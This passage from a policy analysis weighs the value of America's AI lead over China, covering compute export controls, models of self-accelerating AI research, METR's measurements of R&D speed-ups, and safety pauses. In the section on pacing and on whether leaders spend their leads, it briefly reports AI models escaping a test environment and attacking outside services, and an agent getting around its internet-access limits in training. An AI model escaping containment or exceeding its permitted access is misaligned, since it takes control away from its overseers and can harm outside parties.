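The follower is still exactly six months behind, but the leader's advantage grows because the leader makes far more progress in its latest six months than in any earlier six-month period.

The same formula shows what denial adds. Suppose denial accounts for 2.5 months of a seven-month lead. With k = 1 and one month to go, the leader is 8 times as capable as its follower with denial and 5.5 times as capable without it. Denial never multiplies the leader's advantage by more than 7 / 4.5, or about 1.6, however close the date comes. Acceleration makes the whole lead more valuable, but most of that lead would exist without denial.

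The formula holds only under conditions that may well fail. No real quantity becomes infinite, and once the leader's systems approach the best that its chips can support, progress slows and the follower reaches the same ceiling a few months later. The follower must also be unable to copy the leader, because if it can steal the latest model, its lag disappears just when the lag matters most. Finally, the leader must use its advantage to do something with lasting effects before the follower catches up.

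### Returns to software research

In this literature, *software* means everything that improves AI apart from more chips: algorithms, training data and better ways of using a finished model. If AI systems take over the research and double the efficiency of their own software, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest ideas have already been found, so the next doubling needs more research than the last.

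Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the one before, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Epoch AI's best-quality data, on computer vision, gave an estimate of 1.4.

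In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjust that figure to a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Earlier work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns might be high enough for progress to accelerate, and Davidson and Houlden ask how far the acceleration would go. They start from the moment when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They hold the number of chips fixed.

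They guess that this would make software progress 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32, and that software could then improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Drawing these values at random many times gives the following chances.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
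|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden warn that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. All the probabilities assume that full automation has already happened, so they can't be used to predict when it will.

The paper's median values imply much less acceleration than the k = 1 example. In its model, k equals p × (1 − 1/r), where p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress. At the median values, including a p of 0.3, k is only 0.05, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Software would have to improve a millionfold before the pace of progress doubled. Even the paper's highest values of p and r give a k of 0.43.

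At the median, then, most of the burst comes from the initial jump in speed, which alone makes a lead far more valuable. At the recent pace, a six-month lead is a 3-fold advantage in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software. Software progress 8 times as fast would improve efficiency 100-fold in six months, so a company that fully automated its research six months before its rival would have about a 100-fold advantage by the time the rival did the same.

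These numbers may be too high. Weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, but Davidson and Houlden tried a version of the model with a gradual build-up and reached the same broad conclusion. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven acceleration could last for more than one order of magnitude. No one has observed AI training efficiency improving by close to 6 orders of magnitude, let alone 16.

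### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had 900 times as much research labour but no more chips, most of the added labour might be spent waiting to run tests. The length of the delay depends on how well researchers can substitute thinking for computing, for instance by choosing tests more carefully or running them at a smaller scale.

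The figures below show the effect if labour and experiments start out equally important. They use the diminishing returns to parallel work from Davidson and Houlden's median case, in which doubling all research inputs makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

| How well labour replaces experiments | Software progress with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 39 times as fast |
| Moderately (Davidson and Houlden's assumption) | 8 times as fast |
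| Poorly (elasticity of substitution of 0.5) | 1.5 times as fast |

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a company can swap labour for compute, and Davidson and Houlden set it to 1. The second and third rows differ in whether the result is an intelligence explosion or only a brief speedup, and nobody knows which row is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to changing prices. In one version of their model, labour and compute appeared to replace each other easily, and in another they did not. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, call the findings inconclusive.

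A second kind of compute limit comes from training. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly when a developer also has more chips, a company that automates its research but can't expand its training runs will soon stop benefiting from the automation.

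The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. AI is likely to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster, but some of those tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

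For the same reason, a lead could compound in some skills and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities such as software and mathematics than in the broad ones that raise economic output. If so, the cyber advantage described earlier would grow quickly while factories and armies changed little. The need for high-quality data might hold back the broad abilities, because no program can check whether a diplomatic strategy or a hospital's work schedule was the best one.

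These limits weaken the case that a lead compounds, but not the case that compute matters. If experiments are the bottleneck, the side with more chips still progresses faster, though its advantage grows only as its chip supply grows.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that companies could run on themselves. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, a more capable model makes research more productive, and more productive research improves the algorithms. Progress sustains itself if a 1% improvement leads, after one pass through this loop, to at least another 1%.

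They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% better algorithms. So the loop sustains itself if each index point raises research productivity by about 15%, because a 1% efficiency gain then raises productivity by about 1% (0.065 × 15%), enough to produce the next 1% gain.

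The actual figure appears to be below 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that its models made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated, and research includes more than engineering, so the true figure may be even lower. To reach 15% a point, research productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points.

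A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually brings another 0.6%, which brings another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. But progress at that strength still depends on adding chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return on each point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 could hide a recent jump. They do not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

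The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's unpublished test results, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

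METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants, and that AI working alone has contributed little to the most important advances so far.

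Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, and AI should improve fastest on tests of that kind. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In an informal poll in October, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because a worker who finishes tasks faster does not speed up the whole company by as much.

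Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear fast, though it was also calling for the industry to slow down.

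Public data show less acceleration. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. One explanation is that the acceleration shows up mainly in unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, based on released models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder.

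Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly, from 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, to 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Neither figure amounts to a sustained doubling, and METR's estimate of 1.9 reaches two only within its margin of error. But METR and Anthropic disagree about how near the danger point is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

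A doubling of pace is much smaller than the eightfold increase that Davidson and Houlden expect after full automation, but it could still lengthen the lead. If Anthropic moved 1.9 times as fast as before and a Chinese rival seven months behind kept to the old pace, the rival would need 13 months to reach Anthropic's present level. That is an upper estimate, because Chinese developers also use AI assistants and Anthropic's pace may not be typical of American companies.

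Forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by years. thezvi says that METR's finding puts the company several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, and that a naive extrapolation reaches full self-improvement in less than a year. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given dates around 2028 for automating AI research. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In an August 2025 survey, before the recent evidence, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the present trend as ideas get harder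 to find.

### When an advantage becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of what a compounding lead could achieve in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the result a *decisive strategic advantage*, an advantage in technology and other resources great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. His argument compares the length of the lead with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

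Rivals in past technological races were typically months or a few years apart. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins, and nobody will be able to resist it. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together and none will get far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen. The lead that Bostrom's argument requires is therefore roughly as long as the takeoff.

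Davidson and Houlden's estimates put the likely length of the burst of AI progress near the leads that the United States has. They give a 41% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within four months of the full automation of AI research. Denial would not be needed in that case, because a follower 4.5 months behind, roughly where China would be without denial, would not yet have automated its own research. They give a further 16% chance that the burst takes between four months and a year, in which case denial could affect the chance that the lead outlasts it. If every length in that range is equally likely, extending the lead from 4.5 to 7 months adds 5 percentage points to that chance. An extra six months, which denial might provide by 2028, would add 12 points.

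Those figures depend on an invented spread of lengths and on guesses about the burst. They suggest that denial matters in a minority of the cases in which AI research takes off, but the stakes in those cases would be very high.

Three years of AI progress might still not give a decisive advantage. Better AI has to produce something the rival can't resist, such as a reliable way to disable its nuclear weapons, and that may take factories, tests and trained people as well as ideas. Davidson and Houlden think the burst could produce 30 million AI researchers, each far better than any human and thinking 120 times as fast, but even those researchers would have to wait for physical experiments. The strict test for military leads applies here too, and the largest unknown is how long fielding takes.

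A leader might also decline to use its advantage, as the United States largely did with its atomic monopoly. Bostrom considers that precedent and lists reasons human leaders hold back, including moral scruples, fear of losses, uncertainty and disagreement among themselves. He thinks these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI less. But this assumes that the AI makes the decisions, in which case neither the country that built it nor its rival has won the race.

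### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

If being first meant permanent dominance, the country in second place would try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

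Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a rival might respond to an AI project in escalating steps. It would begin by spying on the project, and could then tamper with it covertly, for example by using insiders or hackers to corrupt training runs. It would next move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their transformers and cooling plant are hard to protect, so the three think that states already deter each other in this way. They recommend making the standoff more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

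If they are right, a lead is much less valuable at the point where, under the compounding argument, it should be most valuable. An attack that set an American project back by seven months would erase the measured lead. The leader would have to stop short of the decisive stage or negotiate, and extra months gained by denial would increase both its advantage and the risk of an attack.

Sabotage, however, requires the rival to know when to act, which is difficult if a burst of progress may last only months. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's records and could not tell whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and it would have to persuade its government to attack a nuclear-armed state because of a trend in test scores. The leader could also spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its models, so that an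 attack would only delay the project. Because an attack on American soil could easily start a war, the threat of covert sabotage is much more believable than the threat of a physical attack.

Denial also weakens mutual deterrence, which requires both sides to have something to lose. If China has few advanced data centres, it has less to fear from American retaliation against them. With fewer chips, China is also more likely to find that sabotage and theft are its best way to compete.

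### What denial would add

The calculations so far assume that a follower takes the leader's path at the same speed, only later. Once AI does the research, a follower with fewer chips would go more slowly, because chips both run the AI researchers and test their ideas. Epoch AI expects this effect to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed, though in April it thought the gains were noticeable but not yet game-changing. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

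In Davidson and Houlden's median case, a follower with the same software and 1/R of the leader's compute makes software progress R^(−0.6) times as fast as the leader. The table applies this formula to the ratios of American to Chinese compute estimated earlier.

| Compute ratio | Follower's speed | Follower's time to match 12 months of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (open market, from spending on AI chips) | 44% | 28 months |
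| 7.2 (present estimate) | 31% | 39 months |
| 15.2 (2028, fast growth in Huawei's output) | 20% | 61 months |
| 28.6 (2028, slow growth in Huawei's output) | 13% | 90 months |

Raising the ratio from 4 to 7.2 adds 2.6 months to the lead when progress is steady, but here it adds almost a year to the time the follower needs for one year of the leader's work. The lead therefore compounds in months as well as in capability. This is the best argument for denial, and Anthropic makes it when it says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Money would reinforce the effect, since better models earn revenue that buys more chips, and controls prevent Chinese companies from spending their revenue on American hardware.

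The table overstates China's lag because it assumes that China learns nothing from the leader. If algorithms reached China within a few months, its lag could not grow to 28 months, let alone 90. The lag therefore depends largely on whether the leader can keep its methods and best models to itself. Companies that automate their research have less need to sell access to their strongest models. Withholding access would protect them from distillation but not from spies. A single theft of the leader's software and model weights early in the burst would undo most of what the controls had gained. China could also pool its chips in one project, which would reduce the leader's advantage in research compute without any more imports.

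The timing of full automation matters as much as secrecy. If it comes around 2028, denial will be near its strongest, and the ratio will be high on either forecast of Huawei's output. If it comes after 2032 and Huawei's output keeps doubling every year, China could have at least as much compute as it would have had in an open market, and the controls would have gained the United States nothing for this purpose.

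Even if AI research does not speed itself up, a lead of months is enough to patch important software or break into a network first, and a larger stock of chips runs more AI workers. But a lead of months could decide the balance of power between the two countries only if research accelerates, which is also when the extra months from denial are most valuable. On the evidence of late 2026, AI research has begun to speed itself up, but the acceleration does not yet sustain itself, so the case for denial on this ground depends on a forecast.

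## Using a lead to slow down for safety

A leader can also use its lead for pacing, or slowing down to make AI safer. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The slowdown shortens the lead only by as much as the follower catches up in the meantime, which may be less than the length of the slowdown. Several people who wanted AI development to slow in 2026 therefore also wanted tighter chip controls.

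### What pacing would involve

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They argued that the companies were close to automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. The same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

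In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

Amodei also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. The 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would cover a halt of the same length even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, but the forecasts of China's compute make a two-year lead unlikely.

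IFP proposes a narrower version of pacing. Experts would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations aim to extend the American lead, for example by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking tools or protecting model weights from theft. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favor a longer lead because it would provide more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

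Nobody has set these thresholds yet. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

### How much of the lead a halt uses up

Let L be the lead in months and h the length of a complete halt. Let v be the follower's speed during the halt, as a share of the leader's normal speed. Then

lead after the halt = L − v × h.

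If a leader seven months ahead halts for six months, a follower that keeps its full speed ends one month behind (7 − 6). A follower that slows to half speed, because it no longer has a moving leader to copy, ends four months behind (7 − 3).

| Length of halt | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months behind | 5.5 months behind |
| 6 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |
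| 12 months | 5 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 18 months | 11 months ahead | 2 months ahead |

The starting lead matters just as much. Epoch AI has measured gaps of four to fourteen months since 2023. If American developers had a four-month lead and halted for six months, they would end up two months behind a follower moving at full speed, or one month ahead of one moving at half speed. The lead may also be shorter in the skill that prompted the halt. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody has independently verified that result, and the test covers only part of cyber skill. If the result held more widely, American developers would have no lead to use for making that skill safe.

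The formula may understate how much of its lead a leader can recover after the halt. A leader that stops training new models can keep installing chips and use them all when it resumes, so it loses six months of research but no data-centre construction. If compute gives a fivefold yearly gain and algorithms a threefold one, the lost research accounts for about 2.4 of the six months of progress. A leader that ended the halt one month ahead could therefore regain a lead of about four and a half months after its first full-sized training run. Banning new data centres, which IFP considers potentially draconian, would prevent that recovery.

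### Whether China would slow down too

The half-speed figure is an assumption. Nobody has seen the leading American companies stop for six months, so the evidence for it is indirect.

Some of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American labs. Ámbito's *China depende cada vez más de copiar la inteligencia artificial estadounidense* reports the view that Chinese labs would advance more slowly if American ones did. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that the company might be working on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. American labs therefore seem to influence what Chinese labs work on, as well as supplying training data.

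IFP's estimate that distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap is consistent with a follower catching up at either half speed or full speed while the leader halts. If copying always closes half of whatever gap would exist without it, a six-month halt cuts the underlying gap from 13 months to 7 and the actual gap from 6.5 months to 3.5. The follower gains three months in six, which is half speed. If copying is instead worth a fixed 6.5 months, the actual gap falls from 6.5 months to half a month, which is full speed. The true speed is probably in between, because a follower can keep learning from the leader's existing models during a halt but has less left to learn as it gets closer.

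This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer think the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, not the present one. They want American companies to pace themselves even if China refuses a deal. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that China gets from America. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models.

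A halt would leave Chinese developers without new models to distil, but they would still have their smuggled chips and could still use American coding assistants. Chip controls and security measures would have to deal with the chips and the assistants.

Chip supply provides another check on the half-speed figure. In the earlier forecasts, American compute grows 2.6-fold in 2027, while China's grows by 16% to 60% if it receives no more foreign chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year on both sides, China progresses at 61% to 76% of the American pace. (The lower figure is ln(1.16 × 3) / ln(2.6 × 3).) If Chinese algorithms improved only twofold a year without American ideas to copy, the range would be 41% to 57%. Half speed is therefore a plausible estimate for China if it lacks both chips and ideas to copy, but probably too low if it lacks only one.

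By this calculation, denial is more useful for pacing than the two or three months it adds to the lead suggest. Without controls, the lead might be 4.5 months, and Chinese compute could grow as fast as American compute. Even with algorithms improving only twofold a year, China would move at about 80% of the American pace, and a six-month halt would leave the two sides roughly level. With controls, the lead might be seven months and China might move at half the American pace, so the United States would still be four months ahead after the same halt. Denial would then add about four months to the lead at the end of the halt. The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the twofold figure is the weakest.

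### Limiting research or delaying releases

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis compares two ways of slowing down. In one, the government or the companies limit what goes into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. In the other, companies keep building but hold finished models longer for testing. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It concludes that limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer delays before release would roughly preserve the lead and might widen it.

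Limits on compute set a developer back less than they seem to because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A developer that gave up half its compute would fall back by about three months, as calculated earlier, but it would lose no more ground if its remaining compute kept growing at the old rate. Freezing compute would set the leader back much more because only its algorithms would keep improving. It would move at about 40% of its usual speed, and a follower at full speed would erase a seven-month lead in a year.

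For now, a leader could limit automated research without losing its lead quickly. By METR's figures, Anthropic would still move at about 1.2 times its old pace if it gave up all AI help, so a Chinese developer working at the old pace wouldn't gain on it. A Chinese developer that matched Anthropic's present speed, 1.9 times the old pace, would close a seven-month gap in about ten months. Such limits would slow a leader more as AI did more of the research, so they would shrink its lead fastest when the risks they address were greatest.

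Delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. In its example, copying is worth about six months to China. If American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. Even if China lost nothing from the delay, only the lead by release date would shrink, from seven months to one. American companies would earn less, though ChinaTalk thinks the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

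The essay therefore argues that the United States could regulate its developers without waiting for an agreement with China. Fist and colleagues are more worried that rules on American companies alone would disadvantage them. 80,000 Hours also doubts that China would overtake a slower America, but it relies on the same IFP estimate of copying, so it adds little independent support. The analysis seems strongest for a short slowdown, in which neither side changes much. Over a year or more, Chinese developers could do the research that copying had let them skip, and Beijing could pool their chips.

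Holding models back also delays people who would use them for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders who each look for a substitute while a developer withholds its model. If well-funded attackers find one faster, by theft or distillation for example, withholding delays the defenders more. In the baseline, attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, a difference of four and a half months. Commey chose those numbers for illustration and warns that the result doesn't make immediate release the better policy, because release also equips less skilled criminals.

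Early access helps chosen defenders if they can protect themselves before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Under Commey's assumptions about attackers, defenders who need three months on average succeed in 74% of cases with a six-month early-access window and 80% with a one-year window. Defenders who need a year on average succeed in 32% and 44% of cases, respectively. Keeping a model entirely in-house gives its developer a growing advantage over everyone else, which IFP lists among the risks of automated research.

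### How close races erode caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of why a lead might make developers more careful. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

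A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to reduce its safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as the second value is at least as large, so the safest level that the leader can afford is

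s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose full precautions would take 12 months and enmity is at its maximum of 1. A 4.5-month lead then allows a 38% chance of a safe outcome (4.5 / 12), and a seven-month lead allows 58%. With these invented numbers, the 2.5 months that denial adds make a safe outcome 21 percentage points more likely. If full precautions would take only four months, either lead is long enough, and denial doesn't make a safe outcome more likely.

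The main objection to denial is that chip controls could easily increase enmity between governments, which reduces safety in the model. Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. If enmity would be 0.6 without the controls and 1 with them, the chance of a safe outcome would fall from 63% to 58% despite the longer lead. Nobody knows how to measure this enmity.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger. But denying chips to China doesn't widen any American company's lead over the others. In late November Ahmed reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between Anthropic's best and China's best on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic can't use a seven-month lead over China to slow down if it expects OpenAI to pass it in two months. This is why Amodei's second step is coordination within the industry.

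In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He says this makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation, and racing ahead improves security, and he rejects all three premises. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that a government shouldn't give up permanent safety for a temporary advantage.

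Percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead, and measured in months, the American lead has been fairly steady. So Abiri is wrong that the advantage evaporates, at least so far. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. If the leader stays about seven months ahead whatever it does, dropping safety rules gains it little. If dropping them could add a month or two, the leader would still be giving up the precautions that the lead was supposed to make possible. Abiri's argument doesn't count against chip controls in the same way, because they can lengthen the lead without loosening safety rules.

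### Whether leaders spend their leads

American companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then promised to pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

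These pauses show that a company can stop without obvious harm to its position, but they are weak evidence that leads make companies cautious. A two-week pause uses about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and the companies were responding to incidents that any developer would have had to deal with. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks after it announced the August pause. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic happened in the same months.

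Anthropic's rules make caution depend on a lead. According to Semafor, in February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A longer lead makes that exception harder to use, though Anthropic would decide what counts as significant.

American politicians have shown less interest in using the lead to slow down. Global Times reports that after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the Chinese threat to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind. People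 who think every month counts will not slow down, however long the lead becomes. Denial therefore helps safety only if the government or the companies decide in advance how they will use the extra months.

### Whether denial helps or harms an agreement with China

If both countries slowed down together, neither would need a lead to slow down safely. Noahpinion argues that the Chinese Communist Party is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, and IFP also expects a longer lead to bring leverage. A joint halt would freeze the gap, so a follower should want one if it expects to fall further behind but not if it expects to catch up. Denial should therefore make China more willing to sign if its leaders believe that the gap will widen. China's refusal of most of the H200 chips that the United States offered suggests that it is not yet desperate.

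The Chinese response to pacing was hostile. According to *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, by the research firm Trivium China, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". Experts quoted by Global Times saw calls to slow down and calls to race as two ways of containing China. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Amodei's proposal makes that harder to accept, since it asks China to slow down while the United States tightens the controls on its chips.

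Washington could use denial as leverage, offering to relax the controls in return for limits on Chinese training. But more chips would shorten the lead that protects the United States if China cheated, so the trade makes sense only if inspectors can check how China uses the chips. Fist and colleagues say that no technology for doing this is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on it.

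## How to decide whether the lead is large enough

Halting for safety, patching software and being first through an intelligence explosion require leads of different lengths, so a government considering compute denial has to compare the lead it needs with the lead it would have separately for each purpose. Let N be the lead a purpose requires, L0 the lead without denial and L1 the lead with denial, all in months at the date when the purpose arises.

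### The rule

If the purpose has a threshold, denial is decisive only when

L0 < N ≤ L1.

Otherwise denial is either redundant, because N is no longer than L0, or insufficient, because N is longer than L1.

If every month of lead is worth the same amount v, there is no threshold to miss, and denial is worth its cost C when

(L1 − L0) × v > C.

If a lead achieves nothing, v is zero and denial fails whether it adds one month or thirty.

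Compute denial has the same cost, C, however many purposes it serves, so a government should add up the gains from all of them before comparing the total with C. Denial could be unnecessary for a cyberattack and insufficient for military dominance, but still worthwhile because it makes a safety halt possible.

### One case, three required leads

Suppose the American lead would be nine months without denial and twelve months with it. The compute formula gave similar leads earlier for a 9.3-fold compute ratio without controls and a 16-fold ratio with them, before accounting for any copying.

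If a purpose requires a six-month lead, the United States can achieve it without compute denial, so the three extra months add nothing. A purpose that requires ten months succeeds only with denial, and one that requires 24 months fails even with denial. The value of the three months therefore depends on N, the number of months of lead the purpose requires, which nobody has measured.

If every month of lead is worth the same, the result doesn't depend on N. American firms might eventually lose nearly $50 billion a year in sales to China. The three months would outweigh those lost sales only if each month were worth about $17 billion for every year that the United States holds it. The firms' actual loss is smaller than the lost sales, because they don't pay to make chips they don't sell. While chips are scarce, denial costs them almost nothing, so even a small value per month is enough.

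Nobody knows precisely how large the lead would be with or without denial. Suppose the lead without denial is equally likely to be 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 months, and denial always adds three. A purpose that requires a ten-month lead then depends on denial in three of the five cases (7, 8 and 9). Denial is worthwhile for that purpose if 60% of the value of achieving it exceeds the cost of denial.

The true range may be wider. In his CSIS essay, Barath Harithas expects China to hide important breakthroughs until they are complete, so the United States might discover them one or two years late. It could then measure a twelve-month lead when it has none.

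### Which inputs change the answer

The table changes one input at a time. In the second row, Chinese developers keep copying, which shortens both leads by five months, a figure near the middle of the earlier estimates for distillation. In the third row, effective compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of fifteenfold, while the compute ratios stay the same. The last row shows the leads after denial has stopped working, three years from now.

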